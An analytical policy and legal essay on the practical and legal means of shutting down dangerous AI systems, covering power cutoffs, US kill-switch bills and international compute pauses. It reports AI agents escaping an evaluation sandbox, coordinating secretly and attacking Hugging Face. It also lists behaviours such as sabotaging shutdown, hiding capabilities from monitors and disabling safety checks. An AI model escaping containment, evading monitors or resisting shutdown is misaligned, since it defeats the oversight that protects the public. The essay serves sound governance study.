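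The largest such event came on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took a transmission line out of service. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that about 3,800 megawatts of load moved to backup power, the most that the regional grid operator PJM had ever seen. That is roughly three times what the New Carlisle data centre would draw with its cooling. Power Magazine points out that, inside each building, the switch went smoothly.

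Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running without the grid. These events are good evidence that losing the grid doesn't stop the computers, but weaker evidence about a deliberate shutdown, because those data centres were free to reconnect and order more fuel. Operators often store a day or two of diesel, so a site that officials had surrounded would eventually lose power. But in two days, a developer with 100,000 chips as fast as the H100 could do about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 70% of the threshold in the September House bill.

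Some AI data centres would stop much sooner. Microsoft said in 2025 that it had not installed generators or battery backup for the GPUs at its Fairwater site in Atlanta, because the local grid is so reliable. xAI, by contrast, ran its first Memphis data centre partly on gas turbines it had brought to the site. A company with its own turbines could keep operating without the grid for as long as it had gas. More companies may start supplying their own power. The National reports that President Trump signed a non-binding pledge in early 2026 under which technology companies would provide their own electricity. The pledge was meant to ease the strain on the grid, but it would also make cutting off grid power a less effective means of control.

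### Emergency orders that keep the computers running

The US Energy Department used emergency orders in 2026 to move data centres off the grid, or to let grid operators do so. During a winter storm, it told data centres in PJM's region to run on their backup generators, according to CNA. It gave East Coast data centres a similar instruction during a July heatwave so that residents could use more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). On 12 October, it issued a four-day order allowing PJM to direct data centres and other large customers to switch to backup "if necessary".

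The department's authority to do this comes from section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets it act quickly in an emergency, "with or without notice, hearing, or report". But it can order only temporary connections and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity. Congress wrote the section to keep power flowing. A data centre that obeys one of these orders frees electricity for other users and keeps computing on diesel generators.

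Government lawyers could argue that section 202(c) covers a dangerous AI system, because the section's list of emergencies, though mostly about shortages, ends with "other causes". They would still have to argue that a power to order the delivery of electricity includes a power to forbid it, and the data centre would run on its generators during the dispute. Another section of the Act, which Congress added in 2015, lets the department order measures to protect the grid after the president declares a grid security emergency. That might cover the agent in the white paper's case if it used its access to utilities to threaten the power supply, but not if it only extorted money from hospitals.

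Alongside its October order, the department reported 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation across the country. This reserve is useful in a heatwave, but it is a serious obstacle to shutting down computers by cutting their grid power.

Utilities are also asking data centres to do less computing when electricity demand peaks, which would be a form of throttling. CNA reports that Google has contracts with several utilities to lower consumption at certain sites on request. Most such efforts are still pilots, partly because idle data centres are expensive. One consultancy puts the cost at about $9,000 a minute, or nearly $13 million a day. The contracts are voluntary, and companies can meet them by moving work to another site or switching to backup power, so a cut in one site's electricity use need not reduce total computing.

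### The Texas disconnection law

Texas has gone further than the federal government in preparing to disconnect large customers. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025, four years after a winter storm caused long and deadly blackouts. The law is aimed at sites that draw 75 megawatts or more. For those that connect after 2025, with some exceptions, utilities must have procedures and equipment to cut their supply when a power shortage makes it necessary to disconnect customers. The grid operator can also tell a large site with enough backup generation to use it or reduce demand during an energy emergency.

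Some people called this a kill switch too, but it can be used only when electricity is short, so it could not be used against a dangerous training run when power is plentiful. The law also does not require the computers to stop, since a site that switches to its own generators relieves the grid just as well.

The timing of the Texas condition is the useful precedent. It applies before a site connects, when the owner badly wants a connection and the equipment is cheap to install. A legislature could add a second ground for disconnection, such as an order from a court or AI regulator, and require the site's generators to stop as well. The size threshold would need more thought, because the 10,000 H100s from the earlier example would draw only about 15 megawatts with cooling, a fifth of the Texas threshold, and the four servers in the white paper's case would draw far too little to notice.

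### What a planned shutdown would need

Officials would first have to find the right building. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so Colgan and colleagues expect the possible sites to be smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that train frontier models. The model and the agent may not be in the same place. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in the Arizona Daily Star that an agent consists of a model plus a "harness", the small program that gives the model its instructions and tools. If officials cut the power to one company's model, the harness could switch to a competitor's.

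Once officials had the building, they would need control of everything that supplies its power: the grid connection, batteries, generators, fuel deliveries and any gas plant on the site. The operator's engineers know how these fit together, and a shutdown without their help would be slower and more dangerous. An order could require the operator to isolate the machines from every source of power, and the utility could cut the grid connection if the operator refused. It would help if officials already had a wiring plan and had rehearsed the procedure.

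Whoever cuts the power would also need a way to keep other tenants running. A colocation building may hold a hospital's records or a payment company's servers alongside the AI chips. Each row and rack has its own circuits, so an operator can usually switch off four servers and leave the rest of the hall running. Separate feeds for AI halls would let the utility cut power to those halls alone. They are easy to arrange at a new campus but expensive to add to an old building full of tenants. Neither method would protect a hospital that relies on the AI service itself.

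Cutting power to a very large site could also disturb the grid, which has to keep supply and demand in balance. Voltage and frequency jumped when the data centres disconnected in July 2026, PJM reports. NERC has warned that the risks grow with the size of such losses, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid*. But the July event caused no blackout, even though it was bigger and far more sudden than a planned shutdown of one campus would be. With some warning, the grid operator could reduce generation as the load came down.

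A power cut is easy to reverse. Even after a sudden one, a training run can normally resume from its last saved copy. An orderly shutdown would also save the work done since that copy, but it would give a hostile system several more minutes to act, so officials might choose a sudden cut and lose that work.

### How far the white paper's argument goes

Colgan and colleagues consider only US domestic law and the facilities where US frontier models are in active use. They leave out international coordination and controls inside the model. Their argument is about a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify, and it doesn't show that a shutdown would be impossible in every case. They accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a catastrophe. A president who believed that thousands of lives were at stake could send people to shut down a data centre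 before the courts had ruled, although those people would still have to stop the generators as well as cut the grid supply.

No federal agency or utility appears to have responded publicly to the white paper. Its claim about speed is also untested, since no US authority is known to have tried to cut a data centre's power to stop an AI system. A sympathetic judge might act within hours, or an operator might cooperate as soon as officials called, but Colgan and colleagues would not want to rely on either. They argue that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

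## Government orders to suspend AI systems

Two House bills of 23 July 2026 would each let one cabinet member order an AI company to stop a model. Both leave the company to carry out the order, so neither removes the practical obstacles to cutting the power. They differ on nearly everything else, including whether an order expires.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) the power to order companies to suspend AI systems. It would apply only to a company that operates a "covered technology" or a system built on one, offers that technology to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. A covered technology is an AI system developed using computing power worth more than $100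 million at US cloud prices.

At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the $100 million threshold equals 50 million chip-hours. The developer with 10,000 chips for 90 days would use 21.6 million chip-hours, worth $43.2 million, so its model would be exempt regardless of how it behaved. If H100s did the work at 40% of their peak speed, the threshold would equal about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. The number of operations would rise as computing got cheaper, although DHS would have to update the definitions every year.

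The revenue condition is ambiguous about whether the $500 million must come from one model or from all of a company's covered models together. If it must come from one model, every new model would be exempt until at least the following January, because it would have earned nothing the year before. DHS would presumably count the revenue from all covered models. A start-up's first model would be exempt for a while on either reading.

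Before DHS can issue an order, one of four kinds of "covered incident" must have occurred:

1. Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
3. The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
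4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The second kind of incident requires a disaster, but the third and fourth require no harm. A programming agent that switched off a permission check to finish its task might qualify. However, DHS could issue an order only after an incident had happened. Even strong evidence that a model was about to cause a disaster would not be enough if the model had not yet misbehaved in one of these ways.

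The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would decide when to order a suspension. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the decision. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* says the "catch" is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch.

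Companies would have to be able, at any time, to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary could order any of these, or another action in proportion to the incident. DHS would also have to consider requiring companies to prepare for gentler measures, such as slowing the model, cutting the computing power allocated to it, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version, but it could decide not to. None of the listed measures covers training, so the Secretary probably could not stop a company from training its next model.

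A company under an order must tell its users how the order affects them and confirm to DHS that it has complied. DHS checks compliance by audit or inspection. A company that disobeys could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, this is nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in about $110 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay than to comply, at least until the Attorney General asked a court to enforce the order.

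The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and it must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, without waiting for the Secretary's answer. The bill does not stop the court from putting the order on hold.

The bill sets no expiry date or periodic review for an order, and no condition that would oblige the Secretary to lift it. If the company lost in court, the order could stay in force for as long as successive secretaries left it in place. The Secretary could call such an order a suspension, but the company might find it hard to distinguish from a revocation.

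### The FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a much more elaborate procedure. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the developer earns. (The bill's text gives the threshold as 10 times 26 operations, or 260, apparently by mistake. The intended number appears in the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.) The developer with 100,000 chips in the earlier example would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

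The government could order a suspension when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", so it would not have to wait for an incident. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

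The Secretary of Commerce would decide whether to order a suspension, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security. The very largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside auditor. If the auditor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

An order can suspend or restrict a model's development, including training, as well as its deployment or internal use. It can apply to everyone or only to certain customers, and it can allow work to continue under specified safeguards. It also binds anyone who knows about it and acts together with the developer, which would probably include a cloud provider that kept renting out chips for a forbidden training run. The order normally also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its output, so a developer could not avoid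 it by adjusting the model slightly.

An order would begin as a provisional one and run to this timetable:

1. On day 0, the Secretary serves a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer gets a chance to respond and fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. By day 10, the developer can apply for a hearing.
3. By day 40, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
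4. By day 45, the provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it. A final order needs a written finding with reasons.
5. By day 135, the final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it for up to 90 more days, with a new finding based on the current facts.

The Secretary cannot restart the time limit by issuing a second provisional order on the same facts. Renewals are unlimited, so a suspension could last for years, but the Secretary would have to justify it again about four times a year. Every order must also state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed. A developer that thinks either has happened can apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

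Developers have less access to the courts than under the Kill Switch Act. No court could review a provisional order before a final order replaced it, unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. The developer with 100,000 chips could lose 45 days of computing, worth $216 million at $2 per chip-hour, before a judge looked at the evidence. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, it seems no court could ever rule on whether the evidence had justified the provisional order.

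The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The fine for violating an order is up to $10 million a day, half the Kill Switch Act's maximum. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order can also go to prison for up to ten years, which might deter executives of a rich company more than the fine.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills as written, a company could use this clause to challenge a DHS order under the Kill Switch Act. Congress could avoid the conflict by adding a cross-reference between the bills.

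Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who cosponsored the bill, summarised a revised version on 19 November but had not released its text by late November. Broadband Breakfast reports that the new version would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, whereas the July version would have blocked new state obligations in several areas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Neither account mentions any change to the emergency orders.

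### Leaving the switch with the company

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants companies, not the government, to control AI kill switches. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build one in, and the company would decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). There would be no government order that could be appealed or expire.

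Letting developers control the shutdown switch avoids the danger that an administration would use it against a company it disliked, but leaves the decision to the people who would lose money by shutting the model down. Developers can already stop models on their own machines, so the main benefit of requiring a switch would be some assurance that it exists and works.

On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He argued that an open-ended requirement could affect AI throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the proposal because it could cause more delay.

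High thresholds, like those in the two House bills, would answer part of Paul's objection, since few medical programs cost $100 million in computing power to develop. But many smaller products run on a frontier company's model. If the company shut down the model behind a prescription checker, the checker would stop too, even though its maker was exempt.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

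None of the three bills had become law by early December. The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, who was elected House Democratic caucus chair in November, wanted a vote before the session ended. That month, the committee announced four narrower Republican bills on AI and cybersecurity. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, one would create a board to investigate major incidents, with no regulatory power. Another would help federal agencies shut off AI agents on their own networks.

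Lau and colleagues report that Trahan might go ahead with the FRONTIER Act without its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Kennedy's bill does not appear to have moved since Paul's objection. The day before Kennedy's attempt, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of their AI bills to advance.

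Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 expires with the current Congress and would have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats will be well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for testing models and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

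MeriTalk also describes a rival approach, the American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November. It would require developers to let the National Security Agency test a powerful model before its release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, whereas under the Kill Switch Act a late answer from the government counts against the company.

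### The Hugging Face attack as a test case

Congressman Ted Lieu and his cosponsor introduced the Kill Switch Act in response to the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news report republished on Lieu's website. The Act probably would not have applied to it.

The attack began with an internal OpenAI evaluation that prompted models to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Agents escaped the isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and announced this the next day.

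METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Early accounts had described a single agent. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

OpenAI would almost certainly have met the Act's revenue condition. But it had not released the model involved, and Broadband Breakfast reads the Act as covering only systems that a company offers to others. The Act does apply only to companies that offer a covered technology to others, but its definition of that technology mentions only the cost of the computing power. DHS could therefore argue that once a company sells one covered model, the Secretary can issue orders about all of its covered models, including unreleased ones.

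The exemption for testing is a bigger obstacle. An incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Act defines red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws, as taking place in a controlled environment. DHS could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents reached another company's computers. OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still running and that it had told the models to look for weaknesses. A court might accept either argument. Congress could settle the question by limiting the exemption to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

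Even with that change, an order would have come too late to stop this attack, which ended at least a week before OpenAI identified the source. On 11 July, DHS would not have known which company to contact. The Act would have given OpenAI 15 days from discovery, until 4 August, to report the incident. If OpenAI had refused to contain the agents itself, an order could still have prevented a second attack.

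The FRONTIER Act has no similar problem with testing, because it covers development and internal use. The Commerce Secretary would instead have had to find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Agents that can break into one company without human help might be able to cause harm on that scale, but the Hugging Face attack alone would not prove that they could.

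### Powers that governments already have

Governments can already withdraw some permissions that AI companies depend on. The table lists four such powers, one European and three American, none of which was designed to stop a dangerous computation.

| | EU AI Act, Article 93 | US export licences | US emergency economic powers | US emergency communications powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market | Companies that need a licence to supply chips | People and companies in transactions with a foreign interest | Owners of facilities for communication by wire |
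| Trigger | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | None specified | A declared emergency over an unusual threat, largely from abroad | A proclaimed war or threat of war |
| Who decides | European Commission | BIS, the export regulator | President | President |
| What can be ordered | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Suspend or revoke the licence | Block transactions and freeze property | Close or take over the facility |
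| Appeal | EU courts | Within the Commerce Department, with little court review | Federal courts | Federal courts |
| When it ends | No fixed date | When BIS restores or replaces the licence | After a year, unless the president renews the emergency | Within six months of the end of the war or threat |

The European power most closely resembles the American bills. The Act's timetable gave the Commission its enforcement powers over general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. The Commission formally "requests" a measure, but if a provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers normally have at least ten working days to respond first, except in urgent cases.

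The European power applies to the market, so using it wouldn't necessarily shut down any chips. A developer that withdrew a model from Europe could keep running it in Texas for everyone else. The Act also generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face agents. A recall has little effect on a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

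American export licences are much easier to withdraw. Under the export regulations, BIS can suspend or revoke a licence without notice, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. The government can also impose a new licence requirement at short notice. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that sales of the H20 chip to China would need a licence, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July the government said it would grant the licences.

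If courts uphold it, the November 2026 rule on remote rentals extends export controls to chips already delivered. Export law still gives the government little power to stop an American company from running a dangerous model in an American data centre.

A president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to stop a hostile foreign company from renting American chips. Using it against a US developer's own model would be much harder, because the threat must come in substantial part from abroad and the property must involve a foreign interest. The law also exempts personal communications and the exchange of "informational materials". Federal judges relied on those exemptions in 2020 to block President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. An AI company could argue that a chatbot's answers, or even a model's weights, are informational materials too.

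Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the US president close facilities for "wire communication", which plausibly include much of the internet, during a war or the threat of one. To use this power against a rogue AI system, the government would have to show that the system amounts to a threat of war and that a data centre is a communications facility. If the order closed only the network links, the chips would keep computing. The section also requires the government to pay just compensation.

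The FRONTIER Act would bar the president from using either emergency power to stop a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It would replace these doubtful powers with a clear new one for that purpose, but the president would have to follow its timetable.

### Suspending first and hearing the company afterwards

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away liberty or property "without due process of law". The government must usually give notice and a hearing before it acts, but in an emergency it may act first as long as a prompt hearing follows. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have weighed what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much that risk would fall with more procedure, and what the government would lose by waiting.

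Orders to stop coal mining are a good comparison for orders to suspend AI systems. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop mining immediately if they found an imminent danger. Operators could request temporary relief and get an answer within five days. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York officials had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Court accepted that they could do this without a prior hearing, but it ruled for the trainer because state law did not assure him a prompt hearing afterwards, so he might have served the whole suspension before anyone heard his case.

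Aviation law has a suspension procedure much like the one in the Kill Switch Act. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend a pilot's or an airline's certificate immediately if it finds that an emergency exists. The holder then has 48 hours to challenge that finding, and the reviewer has five days to decide, the same deadlines as in the Kill Switch Act. But the aviation petition goes to an independent agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, which must also decide the full appeal within 60 days. An AI company would have to petition the same Secretary who had issued the order. The only independent review would come from the appeals court, for which the bill sets no deadline.

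The FRONTIER Act is closer to nuclear law, which lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission make a suspension effective immediately when safety requires it. The licence holder can ask to have the immediate effect set aside if the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" instead of adequate evidence, the same standard the Commerce Secretary would have to meet at a FRONTIER Act hearing. The Commission used its power in March 1987, when it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. Although the order took effect immediately, the plant did not restart until 1989.

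Regulators are probably more likely to make mistakes when suspending AI systems than in older fields such as nuclear power. A nuclear inspector can establish whether an operator was asleep, but experts may disagree about whether a test shows that a model could cause a catastrophe. This is a reason for courts to demand more procedure. But a model can copy itself or attack other systems within hours, so delay could also do more harm.

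The FRONTIER Act's hearing would probably satisfy a court. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a law that could make a suspended bank officer wait up to 90 days for a decision, although the grand jury that indicted him had already provided an independent check. The Kill Switch Act is more vulnerable because it guarantees no hearing on the order itself and lets the Secretary refuse a petition by ignoring it. Its best defence is that the company can go straight to court.

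A judge could also be involved from the start. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, without hearing the other side if necessary, so the process need not be slow. But the government would need a convincing case before it could stop a model. Anthropic would be subject to such orders, so it has an interest in making them hard to obtain.

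Customers would have weaker rights than the developer. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government withdrew a nursing home's approval for public funding. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no right to a hearing, even though they might have to move, because the government had acted against the home and affected them only indirectly. A hospital that relied on a suspended model would probably have no right to a hearing either.

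### Stopping a model and freedom of speech

An AI company could also argue that an order to stop its model violates the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's output is protected speech, or whose speech it would be. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Federal appeals courts have treated computer code as speech, but in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) one of them upheld a restriction aimed at what the code did.

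The reason for a suspension order would strongly affect how a court reviewed it under the First Amendment. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials sought to close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. The Supreme Court saw no First Amendment problem, because the closure had nothing to do with the books. An order to stop an agent from breaking into computers would be similar. But if the government stopped a model because it explained how to make a pathogen, the danger would lie in the information itself, and a court would probably apply a much stricter test. The FRONTIER Act allows orders for either reason. It reduces the conflict with the First Amendment by excluding information that is already public, and the government would have a strong case for keeping weapon designs secret.

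The Court has also accepted that national security can justify closing a service that millions of people use to speak. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it upheld a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court relied mainly on concerns about the data the app collected. That reasoning might support an order to suspend a model because of its effects on computer systems, but not an order based on the opinions expressed in its output.

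An order meant to punish a model's political answers would be unconstitutional, but the real motive might be hard to prove. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could justify the order by citing a minor incident in which a model ignored an instruction, and public-records laws would not apply to the non-public evidence the company had submitted. After such an incident, the Secretary could also order the company to suspend an account that seemed likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. A newspaper whose account was suspended this way could not use the Act's appeal procedure, which is open only to the company.

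## International control over a shared pause

If a government suspends AI systems at home, developers abroad can carry on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the US and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. Several proposals would therefore have states decide together whether large-scale computing continues. An early one, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drafted a moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Later proposals explain in more detail how the chips would be stopped.

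### The Compute Pause Button

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to be able to halt training runs above a certain size anywhere in the world. (One co-author works for PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt.) They sort the necessary tools into technical, traceability and regulatory "intervention points".

The technical tools work inside the machines and include renewable chip licences and caps on the number of operations. A developer could get round a cap on each chip by splitting a large training run into many small ones. To address this, in one version each chip sends its results with a receipt recording how much computation went into them. Inspectors could trace the receipts back to the random numbers training started from and add up the total computation for the finished model, however many chips were used.

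Another technical tool is "model locking", in which the chips encrypt the model's weights during training and a regulator or treaty body holds the key. The developer can test the model but can't release it or run it elsewhere without approval. This would make it harder to evade a pause by copying the weights, though it wouldn't stop the developer from misusing the model in its own building.

Traceability tools show where the chips are. Chip factories would report their output and sales to a global registry, owners would record every transfer, and cloud providers would check their customers' identities. Regulatory tools use export controls and production quotas to limit who can make and buy chips. The annual production limits that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs are one precedent for the quotas.

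The trigger would be the size of a training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that regulatory proposals often cite 10²⁵ operations, but they don't set a limit themselves. They reject tests for dangerous capabilities as the trigger because testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. Broader tests could still help to adjust the limit. For example, if a new model matched an older one's performance using a fifth of the computing power, an expert panel could lower the limit.

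To start a pause, the body that issues chip licences would stop renewing them. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe the halt as temporary, but they give no rule for who would end it or on what evidence. This is a serious gap, because the chips would stay off until the licensing body changed its mind. (Suspension orders under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lapse unless the Secretary renews them.)

A state that broke the rules or stayed outside the agreement could lose access to chips, chipmaking machines and chip-design software, and face sanctions. The nuclear precedent is mixed. Most of the 191 states that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty have complied, but North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving and went on to build nuclear weapons. The threat of a cutoff would be strongest against countries that import all their chips. China would be harder to cut off because it has its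 own chipmakers.

### Buterin's soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set out a different scheme in *d/acc* (2025). He would first try making people legally liable for the harm their AI systems cause, and would turn to a pause only if convinced that liability was too weak. The scheme would make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by about 90% to 99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare.

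Buterin proposes that industrial AI hardware contain a trusted chip that needs three signatures a week for the hardware to keep running, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could not stop most chips while keeping one country's or one army's chips running. Buterin wants to prevent such exemptions because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and governments tend to exempt their own militaries from safety rules. The disadvantage is that the bodies also couldn't exempt a data centre that serves hospitals.

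The trigger would be warning signs that a nearly superintelligent system was starting to do things that risked catastrophe. Buterin gives no numerical threshold, so the three bodies would have to judge the signs themselves. Any one of them could start the pause by not signing, and all three would have to sign to end it. The pause is meant to last one to two years, but the hardware doesn't enforce that limit. If one body collapsed or lost its key, the pause could become permanent.

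Buterin would leave 1% to 10% of the world's computing power running, partly to avoid forcing "draconian measures" on small countries. He has no comparable answer for a large country that makes its own chips without the lock and could keep computing after its rivals had stopped. He rejects the idea that the US should win the AI race and then dictate limits to China, and would prefer to limit everyone on equal terms.

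A 90% cut would take years to prepare. Five companies owned 71% of the computing power Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, so even switching off everything they had would not be enough. No existing chip has the lock. If the world's computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the lock from January 2027, chips without it would still supply an eighth of the total in January 2030, and the 90% cut would become possible only that spring. Buterin himself calls the scheme a temporary stopgap. He expects that whatever needs a supercomputer will probably run on a laptop five years later.

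### A halt that begins with the treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. Their draft agreement doesn't wait for a warning sign. The halt begins when the agreement takes effect, and it could last for decades. Existing AI models could stay in use, but new development would face these limits:

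- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100 equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum. The limit of 16 chips makes cheating slow. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need 18 days to reach 10²² operations and almost five years to reach 10²⁴, whereas the developer with 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ in three days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few private individuals. Chips count together if they share a site, have a fast connection or work on the same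 job, so an owner couldn't evade the limit by spreading 160 chips over ten rooms.

The draft also bans research that would make general AI models more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without asking permission. They would still allow research on specific applications such as self-driving cars. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. This could be practical if, as Scher and colleagues believe, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

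An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. Each country could therefore presumably block an end to the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending it but leave the details open. The conditions include several years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. The two governments could easily disagree in good faith about whether alignment research had succeeded, because nobody can measure its success the way they can count computing operations.

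Countries outside the coalition would be barred from owning or operating AI chips that might lead to superintelligence. The coalition would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and would use export controls and sanctions against those that stayed out. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could use other means to disrupt the work. The draft's wording seems broad enough to cover sabotage or military force, and its commentary compares a single superintelligence built by an outsider to a mass thermonuclear exchange. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised AI development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a country with a harmless model that exceeded them would have to rebut that presumption while its neighbours decided whether to attack.

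### How many signatures should keep the chips running?

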